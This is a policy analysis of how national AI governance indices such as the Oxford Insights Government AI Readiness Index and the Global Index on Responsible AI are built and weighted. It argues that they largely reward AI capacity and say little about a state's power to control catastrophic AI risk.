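# National AI governance indices and what they miss about catastrophic risk

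## What is a national AI governance index, and how is its score made?

A national AI governance index gives each country a score for how well it adopts, promotes or regulates artificial intelligence (AI). Publishers of these indices include the British consultancy Oxford Insights, a news company, a university, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and several research and advocacy groups. Oxford Insights' latest Government AI Readiness Index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use it as a benchmark.

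Nearly all of these lists are composite indices, which combine many separate measurements of a country into a single score. Each measurement is called an indicator, such as whether the country has an AI strategy or how many of its people use the internet. A group of indicators with its own sub-score is called a pillar, though some publishers call it a "dimension".

| Index | Publisher | Edition | Countries | Question behind the score |
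|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 2025 | 195 | To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public? |
| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 2023 data | 174 | How prepared is an economy to adopt AI? |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | 2025 | 36 | How lively are a country's AI research, industry and policy? |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media | 2024 | 83 | How much AI capacity does a country have, in total and for its size? |
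| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance | 2024 | 138 | What has a country promised and done to make AI respect human rights? |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Center for AI and Digital Policy | 2025 | 80 | Do a country's AI policies and practices fit human rights and democratic norms? |
| OECD.AI Index | OECD | see the section on OECD.AI | – | How far has a country put the OECD's AI Principles into practice? |
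| AGILE Index | Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, Beijing, with partners | 2025 | 40 | Does a country's AI governance keep pace with its AI development? |

Publishers update their indices at very different rates. Oxford Insights still listed its 2025 edition as the current one in late October 2026. The IMF opened its dashboard to the public in June 2024, according to infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024), and the scores describe 2023, before most governments had done much about AI. In its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI promised a new version of the Vibrancy Tool by the end of 2026. For the Tortoise, Responsible AI and Democratic Values indices, the table gives the editions current in 2025, when the Portulans Institute, a research organisation, surveyed the field.

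Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* sorts nine indices by their main focus. It places four under development and adoption: the Government AI Readiness Index, the IMF's index, the Vibrancy Tool and the European Commission's AI Watch Index. It places the Global Index on Responsible AI and the AI and Democratic Values Index under governance and responsibility. The remaining three, which it places in both categories, are Tortoise's index, Stanford's annual AI Index Report and a Latin American index.

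The division is not strict, but it describes the difference in emphasis well enough. The IMF's index has a pillar on regulation and ethics, and the 2025 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index has separate pillars for governance and resilience, though Puerta Pereira worked from the 2024 edition. He also listed the areas that the nine have in common, such as research, adoption, talent, infrastructure and policy. Safety appears in that list as one item within responsible AI, alongside privacy, fairness and transparency. The one measure in his survey that is specifically about safety, a benchmark called AILuminate, rates language models rather than countries, and he left it out of the nine.

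### From a concept to a rank

The standard guide to building such a score is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The handbook divides the work into ten steps, and most of the important decisions fall in the first six.

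The builder of an index starts by defining the concept to be measured. "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured," as the OECD puts it, and a change of concept can move a country's score even when nothing in the country has changed. Earlier editions of the Oxford Insights index measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, but the 2025 edition covers any way a government might use AI for the public's benefit, including through schools, hospitals and the wider economy.

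The next step is to choose the indicators. In principle they follow from the concept, but in practice a builder who wants to cover 150 countries uses the data that 150 countries have. Where the desired figure does not exist, the builder uses a proxy, a stand-in that should move with it. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, a note on the method behind the index, gives postal reliability as an example, because a dependable postal service needs good logistics, digital technology and skilled workers, and so does AI adoption. The reasoning is plausible, but postal reliability is far from a direct measure. The OECD accepts proxies on condition that builders check them, as far as the data allow.

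A related mistake is to mix inputs with outputs. The OECD gives the example of an innovation index that adds research spending (an input) to the number of new products (an output), and advises including only outputs if the aim is to measure performance. The same problem arises with AI governance. A statute is an input that is easy to find online, but it is much harder to find out whether a regulator has ever used it to make a company change its behavior, especially across 138 countries.

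Some countries will be missing data for some indicators. A builder can drop those countries or fill each gap with an estimate, such as the average of similar countries. A good estimate is fairly safe if the figure is missing by accident. But if it is missing because of its value, as when rich households decline to report their income (the OECD's example), the estimate can be badly off. The builder can't use a statistical test to find out which case applies. The second case is a concern for AI indices because a government may keep quiet about its testing of advanced models precisely because the tests matter.

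The IMF uses a blunter rule, withholding the overall score from any economy that has data for less than a quarter of the variables in any one pillar. In December 2024, it withheld scores from nine economies under this rule, including Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips but which lacked enough data on digital infrastructure. An economy with data for only a third of a pillar's variables can still get a score.

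Now the builder has a table of percentages, counts, prices and survey answers, and needs a common scale. The most common method is min-max normalisation:

normalised value = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Here x is the country's figure, and x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest figures in the sample. Suppose 80 percent of a country's people use the internet, and the sample ranges from 20 to 100 percent. The country scores (80 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.75, or 75 out of 100. For indicators where less is better, such as the cost of internet access, the builder flips the scale. The IMF uses this formula.

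The min-max formula stretches small differences. If countries range from 90 to 95 percent on an indicator, the one at 90 gets 0 and the one at 95 gets 100. A single extreme value also pushes the other countries' scores close together. If five countries have 0, 2, 5, 10 and 150 large supercomputers, the country with 10 gets about 7 points out of 100. If the leader were not in the sample, that country would get 100 with the same 10 machines. A min-max score therefore measures only a country's position relative to the others in the sample. It doesn't show whether 10 machines, or the best-funded regulator in the sample, would be enough for a given purpose.

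Laws and policies have no natural unit, so people have to use judgement to score them. The AI and Democratic Values Index has one of the simplest methods. According to Puerta Pereira, its reviewers answer twelve questions about each country, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no, for a maximum score of 12. Countries that differ widely on a question can therefore both get 0.5.

### Weights, averages and what they hide

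The weight of an indicator or pillar is the share of the total score that it determines. Builders can choose weights with statistical methods or by asking a panel of experts to divide a budget of points among the indicators, but the OECD says that with any method, "weights are essentially value judgements". Most builders weight everything equally, which isn't neutral because the result depends on whether the pillars or the indicators get equal weight. The IMF's four pillars each determine a quarter of the total, but the digital infrastructure pillar has ten indicators and the regulation and ethics pillar has two. A single regulation indicator therefore moves the total several times as much as the number of fixed telephone lines does. If the IMF had weighted all the indicators equally instead, regulation would have had very little effect on the score.

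Weights can also go wrong when indicators overlap. In one European index that the OECD examines, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, so including both comes close to counting one fact twice. Stanford's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Parli, Etchemendy and colleagues, 2024) groups 42 indicators into 8 pillars and addresses the weighting problem by letting users replace the default weights with their own.

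Once the weights are set, the builder multiplies each normalised indicator by its weight and adds up the results. With equal weights, this gives the ordinary average. A country that scores 90 for AI research, 90 for digital public services and 0 for the power to stop a dangerous AI system averages 60, the same as a country that scores 60 on all three. The first country's high scores make up for its zero, an effect called compensation. The OECD handbook illustrates this with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 against 6, 6, 6 and 6, and lists as a drawback of composite indices that they can disguise serious failings in some dimensions.

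Compensation also means that the weights in an average set how many points on one item make up for a point lost on another, although people tend to read them as measures of importance. With equal weights, ten more points for digital services offset ten fewer points for the power to intervene. If the power to intervene has a larger weight, offsetting the same loss takes more points for digital services, but it is still possible. Builders can limit this offsetting with other ways of combining scores, such as a geometric mean or a required minimum, but the plain average is by far the most common.

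The OECD explains that adding indicators together is sound only if the value of one indicator does not depend on the level of another. Its handbook gives a counterexample from ecology, where laboratory experiments found that several acidifying pollutants together damaged plants considerably more than the sum of their separate effects. Safeguards can interact in the same way. Inspectors and a legal right of entry each achieve little without the other, but a country with only one of them still gets half the points when the two are averaged.

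The last step is to rank the countries by score. News coverage typically reports the rank, as in 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan ranks 119th in AI Readiness Index, lagging behind neighbors*, but a rank doesn't show how far apart the scores are. In the 2025 figures that article cites, Kazakhstan is 58th with 56.70 points and Uzbekistan is 62nd with 56.11, so countries four places apart differ by only about half a point. Ranks can also depend heavily on how the indicators are weighted. The OECD handbook applies five weighting methods to 23 countries in an older United Nations index of technological achievement, and Norway's rank ranges from 5th to 16th. Some scores are less sensitive to the method used. The IMF tried a statistical alternative to simple averaging for its index and got equivalent results, but it still advises against using the index for ranking because several of the indicators come from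 surveys of people's perceptions.

A score can be stable and still fail to measure what matters to a given reader. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. An index of AI adoption may be valid for adoption but have very little validity for something else.

### Adoption, ethics and control

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company or other body that trains them. A frontier model might, for example, help a small group make a dangerous pathogen, or act in ways that its operators can no longer stop.

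Catastrophic-risk control is a state's legal power and practical ability to prevent, detect, stop and recover from catastrophic harm. A state needs both, because it may have the legal right to halt the training of a model but no official who can tell when to use it, or excellent technical staff whom a developer can legally refuse to admit.

Control in this sense differs from adoption. Faster broadband, more engineering graduates and more AI in the tax office all raise a country's capacity to use AI, but none of them gives anyone the authority to stop a developer. Iida and colleagues expect a clearer split between "model makers", the handful of nations able to build the most advanced systems, and "model takers", which live with the effects of systems built elsewhere. A model taker can be very well prepared to adopt AI even though a foreign company and government make the decisions that bear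 on a catastrophe.

Ethics is closer to control, and some measures serve both, such as an independent regulator or a duty on companies to disclose what they know. But AI ethics is typically concerned with harms that happen often and to particular people, such as being rejected by a biased hiring system or wrongly refused a benefit. Those people can complain, a court can compensate them, and the regulator can learn from earlier cases how to handle later ones. A catastrophe may happen only once, with no earlier cases to learn from, and compensation afterwards does little to remedy mass casualties. So the state has to act beforehand on a small number of developers, often relying on technical evidence that those developers hold.

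Countries that are good at adoption and ethics will plausibly tend to be good at control too, because all three depend on competent officials and working institutions. The existing scores would then be a proxy for control, but they could be trusted only as far as they had been checked against control itself.

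## What does the Government AI Readiness Index reward?

The Government AI Readiness Index appears in several national AI strategies, according to the Oxford Insights press release *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework* (2026). Like other readiness indices, it measures a country's capacity to build, adopt or benefit from AI, but its Resilience pillar also covers national safety and security. If any readiness index works as a proxy for catastrophic-risk control, this one should.

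### How the score adds up

Oxford Insights grouped the 2025 edition's 69 indicators into 14 dimensions under six pillars. UCLA's *Data Critique* describes the 2024 edition as having 40 indicators under three pillars (Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure), with equal weights at every level, so two thirds of the 2024 score came from industry, data and infrastructure. Governance and Resilience now have a pillar each, which looks like a shift towards protection, though the size of the shift depends on the weights.

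Iida and colleagues print the six pillar scores of all 195 countries but not the weights that turn them into a total. The weights in this table are calculated from those scores and the totals the text gives for 16 countries, not taken from a statement by Oxford Insights. If each total is a weighted average of the six pillar scores, six countries are normally enough to solve for the weights, and the other ten serve as a check.

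| Pillar | Weight | What a high score stands for | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | A clear national AI policy, backed by resources and international cooperation | Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the UK (100) |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | Enough computing power, supporting technology and usable data | United States (91.77) |
| Governance | 15% | Clear principles for AI, public bodies that follow them, and rules that can adapt | Ireland (94.57) |
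| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | A government that tries out AI, expands what works and delivers services online | Estonia (99.63) |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | A mature AI industry, skilled people and wide use of AI | United States (88.16) |
| Resilience | 10% | Management of the social, economic, environmental and security effects of AI | Denmark (90.01) |

For France, the calculation is:

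0.10 × 77.50 + 0.25 × 76.27 + 0.15 × 90.00 + 0.15 × 97.18 + 0.25 × 68.20 + 0.10 × 88.63 = 80.81

That matches the published total. The same weights reproduce 14 of the 16 totals to within 0.01, including the United States (88.36), the United Kingdom (77.75), Canada (74.66), Brazil (69.55) and Chile (59.30). Equal weights don't fit, because they would give France 82.96 and the UK 80.91.

The two exceptions are Australia and New Zealand. The text gives them 73.11 and 61.23, but the weights give 75.73 and 62.70. In Australia's case the printed total is probably the mistake, because it would put the country 13th, and both the text and the table have it 9th, where 75.73 would put it. The odd figures may be left over from the version of December 2025, which Oxford Insights replaced a month later because it contained incorrect scores. (China was 6th in that version, as Cruz (2025) reported in *Philippines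 improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, and is now 8th.)

### What the weights do to the ranking

Under these weights, "AI Infrastructure" and "Development and Diffusion" together account for half of the total score, while "Governance" and "Resilience" together account for a quarter. A country that gains four points in AI Infrastructure can lose ten in Resilience and keep the same total.

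The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranks 19th, one place above Austria, despite much lower scores in two areas. It scores 43.15 on Resilience, below the world average of 48, while Austria scores 79.69. Austria is also 14.5 points ahead on Governance. The UAE makes up for this with better infrastructure, more AI in government and a slightly stronger national policy. Its 12-point lead in infrastructure adds 3.1 points to the total, while Austria's 37-point lead in Resilience adds only 3.7.

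The United States is a more extreme case. If its Resilience score fell from 78.28 to zero, its total would drop to 80.54 and it would rank second, about a quarter of a point behind France. If its Governance score also fell to zero, it would still rank 25th of 195, ahead of Switzerland and India.

France outscores the United States on Governance, Public Sector Adoption and Resilience. The United States still ranks first, by 7.6 points, because its leads in infrastructure and industry are together worth 8.9 points. Ranking countries by the simple average of their Governance and Resilience scores would put Denmark first and the United States 14th.

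CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*, a summary by a digital-policy project, draws the opposite lesson, listing as its first takeaway that governance matters more than technology alone. This is partly right, because a pillar's influence on the ranking depends on how much countries differ on it as well as on its weight. Infrastructure scores run from about 17 to 92, while Policy Capacity scores run from 0 to 100 and Governance scores from 1 to 95. Kazakhstan is 23.4 points ahead of Kyrgyzstan. Policy Capacity and Governance account for 12.2 of those points, and infrastructure and industry account for 6.9.

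*India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, treats the country's 27th place as a sign that its institutions lag behind its market. That is right when India is compared with Spain, in 13th place, because Governance and Resilience account for 5.8 points of the 7.7-point gap on these weights. But infrastructure and industry account for 15.4 points of the 21.8-point gap with the United States, so the claim is mostly wrong for that comparison.

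A government near the bottom of the ranking can rise a long way by writing an AI policy and some rules. Near the top, where nearly every government has both, scores differ largely because of chips, data, companies and skilled people. Most frontier developers work in countries near the top, where a measure of control would matter most.

### The two protective pillars

A high Governance score means that a government has clear principles for AI, applies them in its own offices, and provides what Iida and colleagues call "an adaptive environment for regulatory compliance". That phrase probably refers at least partly to sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Brazil set up the first AI sandbox in Latin America and admitted three companies to it in October 2025. Regulators can learn a good deal from a sandbox, but its usual purpose is to get products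 to market sooner.

Iida and colleagues also try not to favor one style of regulation over another. They write that some governments pass laws while others use "soft law" (guidelines and voluntary codes) towards similar goals. That is reasonable if the goal is fairness in public services, where a ministry can tell its own staff to follow a guideline. Whether a rule is binding matters much more when a frontier developer wants to finish training a dangerous model.

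The countries at the top of the Governance pillar fit this reading. Ireland leads, followed by the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Portugal. The United States is 27th, behind Uruguay and the Philippines. Iida and colleagues attribute the strong results of EU members to the EU's body of AI law, which is coming into force in stages. Under the EU's AI Act, however, the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities have a much smaller role. Ireland's first place may well reflect good administration, but it does not mean that an Irish official could order a frontier developer to stop.

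Resilience is more relevant to catastrophic risk. Its definition covers the social, economic and environmental effects of widespread AI use, but also says a government should be "actively monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security". Iida and colleagues do not list the indicators, but they mention a few in their regional chapters. They say the Pacific did fairly well on Resilience because Australia and New Zealand have each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, and have joined the international network of such institutes. In the chapter on sub-Saharan Africa, they report that 13 countries promise in their AI strategies to monitor risks, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them, and only Kenya belongs to the network.

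These things are sensible to record and easy to check from public documents, but they are very early steps. After promising in a strategy to monitor risks, a government can take years to hire anyone to do it. Membership of the network is no stronger evidence of control. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the network's aim as speeding up the science of AI safety and building a shared understanding of good practice. Joining lets a government learn from colleagues but doesn't give it the right to enter a developer's premises or see an unreleased model.

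Kenya ranks 68th overall but 18th on Resilience, where its score of 70.74 is higher than Canada's (67.57) and the Netherlands' (66.61). Its place in the network presumably helped, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the ITU lists Canada as having an institute too. It is hard to believe that Kenya is better placed than Canada to detect a dangerous capability in a new frontier model.

Denmark's first place is easier to understand. A rich, well-run society may cope unusually well with the changes AI brings, and it might recover from a disaster faster than most. But controlling catastrophic risk also includes prevention, and Denmark has had little occasion to show whether it could manage that, because it has no frontier developer at home. It ranks only 29th for AI infrastructure, behind Indonesia and South Africa. Iida and colleagues note that it has chosen to pool its resources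 for well-defined tasks in Danish rather than compete with companies such as Google and OpenAI.

Safety and security carry less weight than Resilience's 10 percent weight suggests, because they share the pillar with jobs, the economy and the environment. If they make up between a third and a half of the pillar, they account for 3 to 5 percent of a country's total score. Going from zero to full marks on both would then raise that total about as much as a rise of 13 to 20 points in infrastructure.

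### The IMF, Tortoise and Stanford scores

The other well-known indices emphasize capacity even more. In his survey, Puerta Pereira sorts them by whether they measure demand for AI (how well a country can use it) or supply (how much of it a country produces). He classes the IMF's AI Preparedness Index as demand, Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool as supply and Tortoise's Global AI Index as both.

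The IMF's pillar on regulation and ethics makes up a quarter of the total score, as much as Governance and Resilience together make up in the Oxford Insights index. An economy that scored zero on regulation and ethics could still get three quarters of the maximum. This suits the IMF's purpose, because an economy with good networks and a skilled workforce can gain from AI even if its regulators are weak.

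Tortoise Media groups its indicators under implementation, innovation and investment, and a country scores higher by having more of each. The research, economy and infrastructure pillars of the Vibrancy Tool, which also has a policy pillar, work in much the same way. The Hindustan Times piece attributes India's place in Stanford's top three to its talent, research output, digital infrastructure and startups. If a company trains another frontier model, its country's research score rises, and a new supercomputer raises the infrastructure score. Neither score falls if the model turns out to be dangerous or if nobody outside the company has tested it.

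Speed is most explicit in a newer ranking, Boston Consulting Group's (BCG) *AI Maturity Matrix 2026*, which covers more than 75 economies with 33 indicators. IT-Online's *Africa moves from AI ambition to action* (2026) quotes its central finding, that "execution speed is the differentiator". BCG uses "execution speed" to mean how quickly a government turns its strategy into coordinated action across the economy.

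Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China* lists policy and regulation as one of the matrix's six readiness dimensions, covering the quality of governance, data policies and AI legislation. But a law can also help a country by making things easier for developers. Japan moved into the top tier in 2026, and to explain this BCG first cites its "AI friendly legislation" and the investment that went with it. South Korea joined the top tier after building its own models and spending public money on computing power.

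The older indices measure where a country stands at a given time, so they don't reward speed directly. An annual ranking has almost the same effect, though, because a country that makes no progress while others advance will fall. Chatham House (2023), a British think tank, observed that many states had made rising in the rankings a policy goal, and that some indices "actively encourage a race-like approach".

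If a government held back a powerful AI system for six months so that its experts could test it, the delay would tend to lower the country's scores for Public Sector Adoption and for Development and Diffusion in the Oxford Insights index. The country might gain some points under Resilience if the government wrote the testing procedure into its strategy, but those points count for less.

Fast adoption of AI isn't dangerous in itself. Most government uses, such as sorting tax returns or answering questions about parking permits, have no connection with mass casualties or a loss of human control. A country could lead the world in these uses without adding to catastrophic risk, and its readiness score would be uninformative about that risk. The score can mislead when a country's companies train frontier models, because some of the developments that raise it also give the state more risks to control.

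### The case for the indices

The makers could reply that they set out to answer a different question. The IMF wanted to know which economies are prepared to adopt AI, and it would be unreasonable to fault a measure of preparedness for leaving out emergency powers over developers.

The reply works less well for Oxford Insights, which made its question much broader in 2025. Iida and colleagues justify the change partly on the grounds that more capable AI creates challenges "at a greater scale and severity", and that a government's role includes limiting the harm. They also say that governments look to the framework for advice on how to respond to AI as a whole. A minister who believes them could reasonably assume that a high total score means the government is managing the serious dangers.

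However, the index's influence on that minister also depends on how much it costs to raise each score. Ten more points for infrastructure add 2.5 to the total and ten more for Resilience add only 1, but a supercomputer costs far more than a paragraph on risk monitoring. Jamaica rose from 122nd to 99th in the year it published an AI strategy, though the new method may account for some of the rise. A government that wants to raise its score at low cost might therefore do more on safety than the weights suggest, but it would probably do the parts that appear in documents.

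That tendency could grow stronger because Oxford Insights invited governments in August 2026 to submit their own evidence for the index. This should help countries whose work is hard to see from outside, and it may correct some mistakes, but governments will also submit whatever they most want to show.

A better defense of the index is that oversight needs many of the same things as development. An AI safety institute needs people who understand how frontier models work, and they mostly learn this at places that build them. It also needs computing power to run its tests. On this view, the index's points for infrastructure and talent partly measure a country's capacity for oversight.

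The pillar scores give this some support. Nine of the ten countries with the best AI infrastructure score above 67 on Resilience, far above the world average. The exception is the United Arab Emirates, which ranks 5th for infrastructure. But the pattern could easily have another cause, since rich countries with competent civil services tend to do well on both. The link also looks weaker further down the table. Malaysia ranks 24th for Development and Diffusion but scores only 38.33 on Resilience, and Denmark leads the world on Resilience with middling infrastructure. These comparisons all use Resilience as Oxford Insights defines it, which is a weak measure of control.

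Who can use the computing power also matters. The UK ranks 7th for AI infrastructure. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* reports an estimate by University of Oxford researchers that the country hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent. Overseas companies own or control much of the rest. If British officials needed a large cluster at short notice to examine a suspicious model, they might have to ask a foreign company for it, possibly the one that had trained the model.

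A state has some leverage over foreign-owned data centers on its territory because its courts and police can reach them. With the right laws, it could inspect them or switch them off. A measure of control would therefore need separate figures for the computing power a state can use for its own tests and the computing power it has the legal authority to inspect or stop. Infrastructure scores don't separate the two, and they also count machines that the state can neither use for tests nor legally inspect or stop.

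Another problem with treating capacity as a stand-in for oversight is that a testing institute needs only enough chips and experts for the models it has to test. More of either helps it very little but still raises the country's readiness score. If a country's developers double the number of chips they use to train frontier models, while the institute keeps the same forty staff and the same small cluster, the country scores higher on these indices even though the institute has twice as much to inspect.

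## What does the Global Index on Responsible AI measure?

The readiness indices give a country points mostly for having more AI. A responsible-AI index scores a country's commitments and actions on rights, ethics and accountability, so a law that restrains AI can also raise the score. The largest such index is the Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa. The Center published the first edition in June 2024 and the second in July 2026.

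*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2024) defines responsible AI as AI designed, used and governed in a way that respects all human rights and the principles of AI ethics. This definition is broad, and a frontier model that escaped its operators' control would clearly not meet it. Whether the index would capture a government's efforts to prevent such an escape depends on the evidence its researchers collect.

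### From 1,862 questions to one score

For the first edition, a researcher in each of 138 countries answered 1,862 survey questions about developments between November 2021 and November 2023, and a second team checked the answers. The survey has 98 questions on each of 19 "thematic areas". *Strengthening AI governance* (Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, 2025) sorts 18 of the areas into the index's three dimensions and leaves out Public Participation and Awareness.

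| Dimension | Thematic areas |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI Governance | Safety, Accuracy and Reliability; Human Oversight and Determination; Impact Assessments; National AI Policy; Transparency and Explainability; Public Procurement; Access to Remedy and Redress; Proportionality and Do No Harm; Responsibility and Accountability |
| Human Rights and AI | Data Protection and Privacy; Children's Rights; Gender Equality; Cultural and Linguistic Diversity; Bias and Unfair Discrimination; Labor Protection and Right to Work |
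| Responsible AI Capacities | International Cooperation; Competition Authorities; Public Sector Skills Development |

In each area, the researchers looked for three kinds of evidence, which form the index's pillars. The first, government frameworks, covers laws, regulations, policies, strategies and guidelines. The second, government actions, covers steps a government takes to carry out a framework and initiatives it takes without one. The third, non-state actors, covers the work of universities, civil society groups and companies.

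The Center converted the answers into points by fixed rules, put them on a scale from 0 to 100 with the min-max formula, and averaged the 19 areas within each pillar. It then combined the pillars:

total = 0.40 × c_F × frameworks + 0.40 × c_A × actions + 0.20 × c_N × non-state actors

Each coefficient c lowers the scores of countries with weak institutions. The Center built these coefficients from World Bank measures of the rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness and control of corruption, and from ratings of free expression and association by Freedom House, an American research group. According to Kumar and colleagues, no coefficient can fall below 0.25, so every country keeps at least a quarter of its original score. If two countries have identical AI laws, programs and civil society groups, the one with better institutions can score up to four times as high.

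This correction is sensible, because a statute does little good if officials ignore it. But the coefficients measure how well the state works in general, and a country can have honest courts and an efficient civil service without employing anyone who could examine an AI model.

The coefficients also lower the scores of poor countries, which tend to have weaker institutions. Kumar and colleagues report an average score of 64.16 for developed countries and 2.86 for the countries they class as underdeveloped. Most of that gap comes from the evidence, not the coefficients, since those countries would have averaged at most 11.4 without them.

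They also find a correlation of 0.87 between scores for responsibility and for technical robustness. The Center adjusts both scores with the same measures of a country's institutions, which probably explains some of the correlation. The figure may therefore overstate how far countries that are good at ethics are also good at safety.

The Netherlands came first in 2024 with 86.16 points. Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States followed, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024). About two thirds of the countries scored 25 or less.

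### Where safety appears

Only one of the 19 areas has safety in its name. The guidance for that area, *Safety Accuracy and Reliability Thematic Area Narrative* (Adams and Stone, 2025), defines AI safety as using technical solutions to make sure that a system works reliably and neither causes new harms nor worsens existing risks. Accuracy involves removing or correcting bad data so that an algorithm's results are right. A reliable system works properly for a given period and produces consistent results that others can reproduce.

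Under frameworks, the researchers were to look for rules or guidelines that set requirements for accuracy or reliability. Under actions, they could count a draft law, a working group, or a body that checks whether others comply with safety policies. Under non-state actors, they could count companies, universities or campaign groups that promote such standards.

Accuracy and reliability are useful criteria for a medical scanner or a factory robot, but less useful for dangerous capabilities. A frontier model that gave correct, reproducible instructions for making a pathogen would be accurate and reliable in this sense, but would fail the broader definition of safety.

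Some of the guidance could apply to frontier AI. Adams and Stone write that AI systems shouldn't pose disproportionate risks under foreseeable misuse, which could include someone using them to build a weapon. An AI safety institute could count as a supervisory body. But Adams and Stone don't mention frontier developers, tests for dangerous capabilities, protection against model theft, loss of control, or emergency powers. One of the area's 98 questions might still bring in evidence on these subjects, but a researcher who followed the guidance would have little reason to look for it.

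Adams and Stone illustrate all three pillars with Japan. For frameworks, they cite guidelines on the reliability of AI in industrial plants, which Japan's economy ministry published with two other government bodies in March 2021. The guidelines help plant owners get accurate results from AI, to improve both safety and productivity. For government actions, they cite two Japanese institutes' work on national and international AI standards, and the meetings Tokyo hosted on those standards. For non-state actors, the example is the technology company Fujitsu, which set up an outside advisory committee on AI ethics and, in 2022, an ethics and governance office.

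Suppose this evidence earned Japan full marks in all three pillars of the safety area, and its coefficients were 0.9. The guidelines would add 100 × 0.9 × 0.40 / 19 = 1.9 points to Japan's total, the standards work another 1.9, and Fujitsu's efforts 0.9, for a total of 4.7 points. The marks and coefficients here are invented, and Japan's real marks may also rest on other documents, since the guidelines came out before the period that the first edition covers. Even with full marks and perfect institutions, the whole safety area would add only 5.3 points out of 100.

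A new law that let officials halt the training of a dangerous model would presumably count as a framework in the same area as the factory guidelines. Both would count toward the same total of about two points, so the law would not raise the score of a country that already had full marks there.

Adams and colleagues state that the index does not measure "the actions or impacts of big tech and AI companies". Companies that work on responsible AI do count toward a country's score as non-state actors, and the researchers found more than 350 such private-sector bodies. A developer can therefore raise its country's score by opening an ethics office, with no deduction if it releases a model without testing it.

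Adams and colleagues found government frameworks on safety, accuracy and reliability in 34 of the 138 countries. They report that 38 countries had taken steps in the area, and that 36 percent had a framework, government actions or both. If the 38 are the countries with government actions, which fits the figures, only about 22 countries had both. IDFI, one of the Center's partners, describes the 34 countries' documents as "binding" in its summary, *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results*. That overstates the finding, because the index also counts strategies and guidelines as frameworks.

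Human Oversight and Determination is one of several other areas that sound relevant to catastrophic risk. It could cover loss of control, but the cases Adams and colleagues describe concern decisions about individual people. For example, Croatia amended its labor law in 2022 to keep a human involved in automated decisions about workers, and a Philippine bill would let people choose a human alternative to an AI system.

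The Impact Assessments area is more promising, since a government could require a frontier developer to assess catastrophic risks before training a model. Frameworks in 43 countries provided for impact assessments of some kind. However, the index mainly covers assessments of harm to people's rights.

International Cooperation was the highest-scoring area in every region. Most countries earned their points there by citing their adoption of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. All 193 UNESCO member states had adopted it, so those points do very little to show which countries share warnings about dangerous models.

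### The second edition

The Center had planned the second edition for early 2025 but released it in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, as Financial Nigeria reported. It covers 135 countries and the period from November 2023 to September 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) reports a research network of over 150 people and more than 100,000 data points. The Center's launch press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, gives a lower figure of more than 68,000 data points, which may cover only what the 135 country experts collected.

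The Center reorganized the index after consulting regional experts. Its five dimensions are now trust and safety, labor and skills, inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, and the use of AI in public services. Its pillars are AI Policy, Civil Society Engagement, and Enabling Conditions. The most useful change is that researchers now distinguish more clearly between having a framework and implementing it. In the first edition, the Center used government actions as a stand-in for how well the frameworks worked.

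Norway leads the new ranking with 74.66 points, followed by Italy (72.71), Ireland (71.39), France (70.32) and the Netherlands (69.58). Germany, the UK, Slovenia, Latvia and Estonia complete the top ten. The average score is about 35. The Netherlands has lost more than 16 points since 2024, but the Center changed its method in between, so the drop isn't good evidence that the country governs AI worse.

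Kyrgyzstan ranks 119th in the Government AI Readiness Index but second in Asia in the Global Index on Responsible AI, with 51.64 points, ahead of South Korea (47.69) and Singapore (45.21). That ranking is quite possible if the index measures how much a government has done to protect people's rights from AI, but it would be very surprising if the index measured the ability to oversee frontier developers.

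The new edition's findings on enforcement are its most valuable part for readers interested in control. The Center counts a "case" whenever a country has a framework on one of the index's topics. It found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases with active frameworks, and in 45 percent of those in the Global South (roughly, the world's poorer countries). Of 215 recent AI-related frameworks, 164 are non-binding. Non-binding frameworks account for 78 percent of cases in the Global South, compared with 42 percent in the Global North.

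African governments have implemented about 66 percent of their frameworks on labor and skills, but only about 20 percent of those on the ethics and sustainability of AI, the subject on which they have written the most policy. Running a training course is presumably easier than making a company or a ministry change what it does.

The 55 percent figure probably overstates enforcement. The Center accepts budgets, consultations, programs and standards as signs of implementation, along with oversight bodies and monitoring. A ministry can therefore show signs of implementing its AI law by holding a consultation, without having enforced the law. If barely half of ordinary AI policies get even this far, a new law on frontier AI shouldn't get much credit until someone has used it.

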